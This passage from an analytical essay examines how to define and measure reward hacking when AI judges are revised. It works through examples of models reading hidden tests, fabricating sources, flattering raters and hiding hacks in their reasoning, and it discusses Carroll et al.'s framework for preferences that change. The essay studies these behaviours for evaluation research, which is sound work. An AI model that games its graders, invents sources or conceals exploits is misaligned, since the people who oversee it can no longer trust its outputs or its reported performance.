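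A verdict on an attempt doesn't establish what the model could have done honestly. Scoring the attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task, although it may have cheated on something it could have solved, while scoring it as a success assumes the model could do work it never did. Discarding the attempt avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust.

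The count of cheating attempts is uncertain too. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) acknowledges that its automatic detection methods flagged many innocent runs, so people reviewed them. The attempts also don't show whether any judge had rewarded similar tricks in Sol's training.

### Whether a revision discovers a hack or creates one

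Suppose J2 rejects 200 outputs that J1 passed. Whether each output was a hack all along or became one when the company adopted J2 depends on why J2 rejects it.

When J2 corrects an error, it reveals an existing hack. The answers from Su's model were wrong when it wrote them, and replacing the judge's prompt did not change that. GPT-4o's flattery likewise conflicted with the Model Spec before anyone withdrew the update. A correction can also show that an output was good, as with the patches that used a different function name. On this view, the 120 outputs that J2 rejects for errors were already hacks when J1 rewarded them, and the company learned this later.

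By contrast, J2 rejects 80 outputs because the company's aim changed. While the company wanted thorough answers, nothing about those outputs made them bad, including anything not yet discovered. They met that aim but fail the new one, so the revision makes them hacks, and only by the new standard.

The revision created the hacks in the sense that it made a preference for short answers the standard in force. Someone might object that long answers failed that standard even before the company adopted it. They did, but every output fails countless possible standards, and long answers have also always failed a preference for answers in rhyme.

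A swayed judge's new verdicts may fit neither description. Suppose a closer look at the 120 shows that J2 rejects 20 of them only because its raters had grown tired of a phrase the model used constantly. The company has then discovered 100 hacks, or 14.3% of J1's passes, and created 80. In the other 20 cases, nobody found an error or decided to change the aim, so the new verdicts are mainly evidence about the raters. If people who haven't read hundreds of these answers also object to the phrase once someone points out what is wrong with it, the raters had found a real error. If the company considers the raters' new taste and adopts it, it has changed its aim from that day on. Until one of these happens, the revision alone is not a good reason to reclassify the 20.

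The goblin case mixes discovery with a change in preference. The designers of the Nerdy reward would probably have objected on the first day if they had seen a forecast of how often the word "goblin" would appear, so OpenAI did learn something about the habit. It learned nothing similar about an apt goblin in a playful answer, and anyone who now marks that answer down is applying a newer preference.

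Lawyers have long had a similar dispute about courts that overrule a precedent. William Blackstone held, in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), that a court which overturns a plainly unjust or absurd decision is declaring that the decision never was the law, not making new law. Jeremy Bentham thought judges obviously do make law, and do it after the fact. He compared this to a man training his dog by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it.

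Blackstone's view fits well when a revision corrects an error, and Bentham's fits when it changes the aim. It can be hard to tell which a court has done, because a court that wants to change the law has reason to present the change as a correction. A company has the same temptation, but it doesn't have to classify every changed verdict the same way. It can record a reason for each kind, as it must to split them into 120 and 80.

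### The output's status and the model's fault

Bentham was complaining about unfairness to people who acted before a rule existed, which is a separate matter from whether their acts violate the rule. The same distinction applies to models. Whether an output is a hack depends on how the judge in force and the reference score it. The model is at fault, as the term is used here, if it departed from the guidance it had been given, or could infer, when it produced the output. This doesn't assume that a model can deserve blame.

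The two can come apart in both directions:

| | Guidance at the time ruled it out | Guidance at the time allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the newer standard | Sol extracting hidden source code | A thorough long answer, after the company comes to prefer short ones |
| Passes the newer standard | A report of conflicting sources written under the first brief, which asked for definite answers | A working patch that older tests rejected over an unmentioned name |

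If a model had reported a conflict between sources under the first brief, J1 would have been right to mark the answer down, because the model had departed from its instructions. The company later asked for such reports, so the old answer would look good by J3's standard, but the model still would not have followed the first brief.

The same output can be acceptable under one instruction and a fault under another. A goblin metaphor in a Nerdy answer followed an instruction to be playful, but the same metaphor in Codex violates an explicit ban when the question has nothing to do with goblins. GPT-5.2 spoiled a measurement by using a parameter it remembered, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention any instruction against doing so, so the incident is poor evidence that the model was at fault.

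What a model could infer is harder to establish than what it had been told. A language model can presumably infer that anyone who asks a factual question wants a correct answer. But Su's model mostly couldn't give one. Its responses contained the known answer about as often as the untrained model's, so training had changed how it responded when it lacked the answer. Any fault was in the made-up "Key context", not in the failure to answer correctly. Training had also repeatedly rewarded this way of responding, so the reward conflicted with the obvious purpose of the question.

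The inference is easier for Sol, because evaluators who hide a test suite don't want the model to read it, and the model can work that out without a written rule. The wording of the task description still matters somewhat, because an exploit violates less guidance if the description states only that the score is what counts than if it includes an instruction to solve the problem without looking at the tests.

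Some developers deliberately separate whether an output is a hack from whether the model is at fault for it. Rogero describes a method called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The resulting hacks still fail the developers' reference, so they still show where the judge is weak, but the model is following instructions when it produces them. Anthropic found that learning to hack without such permission sharply increased other bad behaviour, including deception and sabotage of safety research. Inoculation prompting reduced that effect, although researchers don't understand well why it works and have found gaps in it. If permission changes what a model learns from the same hack, a developer who reclassifies old outputs needs to keep the instructions the model was given as well as the scores.

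## Whether one reference can serve every purpose

A developer who has kept the old outputs, scores and instructions can check them against any of the four references, but using one reference for every decision would be simpler. The closest existing study of such a choice, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), is about which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve when those preferences change, sometimes because of the system itself. Applying its results to revised judges means treating each version of the judge as analogous to the same person at a different time.

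### Preferences that change

Their model is a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has a set $S$ of world states, a set $A$ of actions and a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A transition function $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the action. An action can therefore change the person's standards as well as the world.

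Let $V_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average over $H$ steps by the standard $\theta$:

$$V_\theta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R_\theta(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_\theta(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\cdots+R_\theta(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H)\big].$$

A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher $V_\theta$. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues assume that the reward functions and the way they change are known, so learning more about the person wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

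In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

| Who evaluates the action | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The process is normatively ambiguous because the system should never show Bob conspiracy theories by his natural standards, but always should by a conspiracy theorist's. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's evaluations, each made in his cognitive state at the time. Over two steps, doing nothing scores 20 and showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 30 and showing them scores 100. With any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximizes the sum turns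 Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues call this sum real-time reward, and it is one of eight objectives they compare. It corresponds to scoring each behaviour with the judge in force, which can't reveal a hack because every hack passes that judge. Four of the other objectives resemble the four references:

| Objective | Preferences that evaluate every step | Closest reference | Bob's total over three steps: conspiracy theories / nothing |
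|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those Bob had at the start | Original intent | −300 / 30 |
| Final reward | Those Bob has at the end | Latest judge | 300 / 30 |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Idealized final judge | −300 / 30 if natural Bob is correct |
| Natural shifts reward | Those Bob would have had at each step without the system | Counterfactual unexploited judge | −300 / 30 |

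Of the remaining three objectives, one maximizes real-time reward without changing how preferences would otherwise have developed, one optimizes only one step ahead, and one requires agreement among all the reward functions.

Final reward gives the system the most freedom to manipulate. Even over a single step, showing Bob conspiracy theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 10, because Bob evaluates the step after it has made him a conspiracy theorist. J3 likewise approves the assured tone because its raters had come to like it.

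Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system keeps him that way and turns him back if he recovers by chance. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later may not help, since by then he wants to stay as he is. Similarly, a company that trained every new model on its first brief would keep penalizing reports of conflicting sources even after deciding it wanted them.

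An AI that optimizes initial reward can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and rates it at −10 per step, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

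Natural shifts reward has the same result here. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept wanting to be a poet, so the reward evaluates every step by that ambition. It also leaves out any improvement in a person's standards beyond what would have happened anyway, much as the unexposed judge can't learn from a model's exploits.

Privileged reward works well if someone chooses the right preferences, but it doesn't specify how to choose them. If they choose Derek's ambition, he ends up miserable again. Carroll and colleagues place Yudkowsky's proposal in this category and doubt that anyone could reach the ideal state of mind it requires.

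They also argue that the numbers may not determine the right choice. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise or leave her on the couch. When she is tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. When she is energized, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone. Bob's rewards and transitions are the same. Yet someone could reasonably side with the energized Diana, whom the AI has influenced, and with the natural Bob, whom it hasn't. No formula that uses only the rewards and transitions could produce both answers.

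The question-answering company's three judges gave the assured tone 4, 4 and 9, and gave reports of conflicting sources 2, 2 and 8. Both behaviours fail twice and then pass, but the assured tone passed because the raters had been reading too many confident answers, while reports of conflicting sources passed because the company had changed its aim. A formula applied to the scores would probably treat them alike, so the company needs a record of why it made each revision.

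### People and tools

The analogy fails in an important way, because designers may discard a judge as they would any other tool, but they may not treat a person that way. Bob the conspiracy theorist still has a life to lead, and someone who overrides his wishes needs a justification. The company owes J1 nothing. If J1 gave padding an 8 by mistake, the company can disregard that score in favor of J2's and delete J1.

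Carroll and colleagues' objectives also differ from a reference in that they determine what a system will do next, whereas a reference classifies what a policy has already done. Original intent produces lock-in only if the company also trains the model on it. A chart that measures hacking against the first brief may mislead its readers, but it doesn't keep the model from changing.

The analogy does partly hold for the people behind a judge, such as the raters whose taste changed before J3. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that people form their preferences partly through interaction, including by answering questions about them. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when its results are given as survival rates than as the equivalent death rates. If they are right, even the raters' first scores depended partly on how the company framed the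 question. Kanwal and Tran want developers to govern how AI systems influence preferences, as well as ask which preferences to satisfy.

### Requiring every standard to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing among a person's selves. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every reward function finds it at least as good as inaction:

$$V_\theta(\pi) \;\geq\; V_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad\text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

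where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy can improve on by one reward function without losing by another. They compare this to a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who held that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. Asking only afterwards would have the same fault as final reward.

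The test can permit influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI may encourage either career because the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. But in Bob's case, the test rules out every policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory. Over three steps, such a policy scores at most 10 + 10 − 100 = −80 by his natural standards, compared with 30 for inaction. Only inaction passes, because it is always at least as good as itself.

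The analogous rule for reward hacking would call a behaviour a hack only if it fails all four references. Of the five behaviours in the worked example, only padding does. Thorough long answers pass original intent, the assured tone and the invented sources pass the latest judge, and reports of conflicting sources fail only original intent. The rule also could never count a habit learned under the latest judge as a hack, because that judge accepts it.

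Even the verdict on padding depends on the audit of human-written answers. Without it, the unexposed version of the counterfactual judge would pass padding too, and the rule would reject none of the five behaviours. Clearing a behaviour only if it passes all four references is no better, because none of the five does.

This kind of caution makes more sense for an AI that can leave Bob alone than for a company that has to train and release models. If the company waits for full agreement about the assured tone, J3 keeps rewarding that tone in the meantime.

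### Four requirements

An alternative is to start from what a reference should do. Four requirements seem reasonable for the purposes discussed here: the policy should not be able to move the reference, the reference should account for errors once someone has discovered them, developers should be able to apply it now, and it should not hold a model to standards the model could not have known. The table uses the unswayed version of the counterfactual judge, which keeps what people learned from exploits.

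| Requirement | Original intent | Latest judge | Idealized final judge | Counterfactual unexploited judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy can't move it | yes | no | yes | yes |
| It takes in discovered errors | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Developers can apply it now | yes, with a dated brief | yes | no | partly |
| It doesn't fault a model for standards it couldn't have known | partly | no | no | no |

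Several of these cells are open to dispute. The idealized judge gets a "yes" for resisting the policy, although a policy fooled gpt-oss-120b when researchers used it as their gold judge. That experiment is evidence that a stand-in for the idealized judge can fail, which is why the idealized judge gets a "no" for being applicable now. The counterfactual judge gets a "partly" for being applicable now because a company can compare raters who have read many of the model's answers with raters who have read few, but can't rerun history.

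Original intent covers some discoveries but not others. If a customer shows that a cited source doesn't exist, the answer already fails the first brief, which asked for accuracy. But when the mistake is in the brief itself, as with the fusion reactor's coils that nobody had thought to exclude, the answer can only be judged against the designers' wider purpose. The latest judge's "yes" assumes that developers build each correction into the judge and keep it there, but some systems drop idle criteria.

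The last row is the hardest to satisfy. The latest judge and the counterfactual judge both fail it because they reject long answers written when the company wanted long answers. The idealized judge uses facts that nobody had. Original intent does better because it at least existed when the model was trained. But a model trained under J3 may never have seen the first brief, and under that brief, the model would still be at fault for reporting conflicts between sources, which the company now asks for.

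If rejecting an answer also meant faulting the model, no reference could fully meet both the second and the fourth requirement. Suppose a model cites a trusted medical study in January, and in June investigators discover that the study's data were fabricated. A reference updated with the discovery would reject the January answer and so fault the model, although nothing available to the model at the time ruled the study out. A reference could excuse the answer only by leaving out the discovery. The company can avoid this conflict by judging separately whether an output is bad and whether the model was at fault, but it then needs a different reference for each question.

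### Which reference suits which use

The idealized final judge is the best target for repairing a judge. The aim is to find all the current judge's errors, including those nobody has noticed yet, and only the idealized judge, of the four references, covers them all. Developers have to infer its verdicts from evidence such as checked citations or the opinion of a judge with different weaknesses.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* has a similar structure. Designers usually write a reward function, train a policy, watch what it does and edit the function by hand. The paper's method automates the editing by adding a learned correction $g_t$ to the original function:

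$$\hat r_{t+1} = \hat r_{\text{proxy}} + g_t.$$

A person compares the trained policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and the method fits the correction to these preferences. It discourages corrections where the original function already ranked the pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, it tends to lower the score of the worse behaviour rather than raise the score of the better one. If J1 gave a padded answer 8 and a plain one 6, and the person preferred the plain one, the method would tend to push the padded answer below 6. The paper measures success against a ground-truth reward that it assumes exists but nobody can observe directly.

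That assumption is acceptable for corrected errors, but any bias in the preferences the method receives will carry over into its results. Raters who had come to like the assured tone would prefer it to a careful answer, and the repair would leave J3's bonus in place. The company should therefore collect these comparisons from people who have read few of the model's answers and can see the evidence.

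Deciding whether to train a behaviour out calls for a different reference, because the company has to decide what its product should do now. The unswayed counterfactual judge fits best. Using it, the company would train out padding, long answers and the assured tone, and keep the reports of conflicting sources. If the company used the latest judge, it would keep the assured tone, and if it used original intent, it would remove the reports. The unswayed judge misses the invented sources until somebody checks a citation, but the company can't act on an error that nobody has found. The company can also train out long answers without calling them a hack, by saying that it now prefers short ones.

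Comparing hacking rates across models requires the same reference for all of them, so the original intent, in written form, is the best choice. If an outside organization runs the comparison, the intent that matters is that of the people who designed the test. If the company compares its own generations, it should use only the parts of the brief that haven't changed. If it measures accuracy alone, one of the three behaviours learned under J1 fails (the invented sources), as does one of the two learned under J3 (the assured tone). The rate rises from 33% to 50%, but the rise no longer comes from counting something the company had asked for.

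Judges can disagree about what happened even when the standard is fixed. *Incident-Arena* (2026) compared several language model judges on the same runs by AI agents. The judges agreed more about which runs were relatively suspicious than about which category each run belonged in. The paper cautions that this agreement isn't evidence that any of the judges is accurate. Changing the judge may therefore affect the ranking of runs less than it affects the measured hacking rate.

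The verdict also depends on what the judge can see. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and a Claude judge and a GPT judge both labelled 681 runs as reward hacking. In one type of task, the evidence for all 41 runs they agreed on came from the course of the run, not from anything directly visible in the code. A judge that read only the code might well have missed them. *BAITBENCH* also added a third judge to check robustness, and described it as "not ground truth".

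A single hacking rate can also mislead readers about how a model will behave elsewhere. When Roth and colleagues extended their planted shortcuts to 21 games, a model's tendency to hack in one game didn't predict what it would do in another, even when both games had the same type of shortcut. This was partly because some planted bugs were easier to find. Two models can be compared only if they had the same opportunities to hack.

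To judge whether a model knowingly cheated, the company needs the guidance in force when the model acted. For habits learned under J1, that guidance is the original intent as the designers conveyed it to the model. For later habits, it also includes every change of aim the designers had announced by then. Violating the guidance doesn't prove that the model knowingly cheated, because it may not have recognized the violation.

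*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses a grading prompt that separates these questions. Each task openly states an exploitable metric, and the judge receives one example of a hack and one of an honest answer. The judge decides from the final answer alone whether the model exploited the metric, and decides separately whether the written reasoning shows the model considering the exploit. The judge does not mark a model as a hacker if it thought about cheating but then did the work honestly.

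*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) further sorts confirmed hacks by whether the model's reasoning acknowledges, hides or disguises them. In one setting, the judge labelled 69.9% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's hacks as acknowledged and all of Gemma-3-12B's as hidden. On 150 of the Qwen model's hacks, the judge's labels matched a person's independent labels 93.3% of the time.

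Reasoning that acknowledges a hack is fairly good evidence that the model knew what it was doing. Reasoning that doesn't mention the hack is harder to interpret, because the model may have been concealing the hack or may never have recognized it as one. If the judge and a person agree, they read the text the same way, but both could be wrong about what produced it.

### The freedom to choose a flattering reference

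A critic could reply that this division lets developers choose whichever reference makes them look best. The five behaviours in the worked example show how much they could gain:

| Reference | Behaviours that count as hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest judge | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Counterfactual unexploited judge | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Idealized final judge | 3 of 5, with one open | 60% to 80% |
| Original intent | 4 of 5 | 80% |

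For the two behaviours learned under J3 alone, the rate is zero by the latest judge, 50% by the counterfactual or idealized judge, and 100% by original intent. A developer could report the zero for its own model, saying it was deciding what to train out, then use original intent for a competitor's model, saying it was making a comparison, and each explanation would sound reasonable by itself.

The best protection is for developers to name the judge version and the reference with every rate they report, and to choose both before they see the results. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) defines exploitation in this kind of detail. Every 10 training steps, a policy answers each of 100 problems twice. An answer counts towards the exploitation rate for a type of loophole if it belongs to that type, is wrong by the gold standard and passes the training judge. Exploitation begins only when the rate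 exceeds its value at step 0 by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations, so the judge's initial errors don't count as hacking. For example, if 8 of the 200 answers had qualified before training, at least 18 would have to qualify in both evaluations.

Developers also have to specify which outputs they are counting. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates two hacking rates from the same labels. The first is the share of all the trained model's outputs that a judge labels as hacks. The second is the share of hacks among only the outputs that received a higher training reward than the earlier model's. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 outputs are hacks, and that 300 outputs received a higher reward, including 120 of the hacks. The first rate is then 15% and the second is 40%.

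Naming the reference in advance prevents a developer from switching after an embarrassing result, but not from choosing a reference that guarantees a good result. A developer who promises to measure a model against the judge that just trained it can always report zero, so developers should not report that figure as a hacking rate. They may also find a reason to change the reference partway through a study, as the company would if a customer exposed the invented sources. They can then add a rate against the corrected reference, as long as they still publish the rate they promised.
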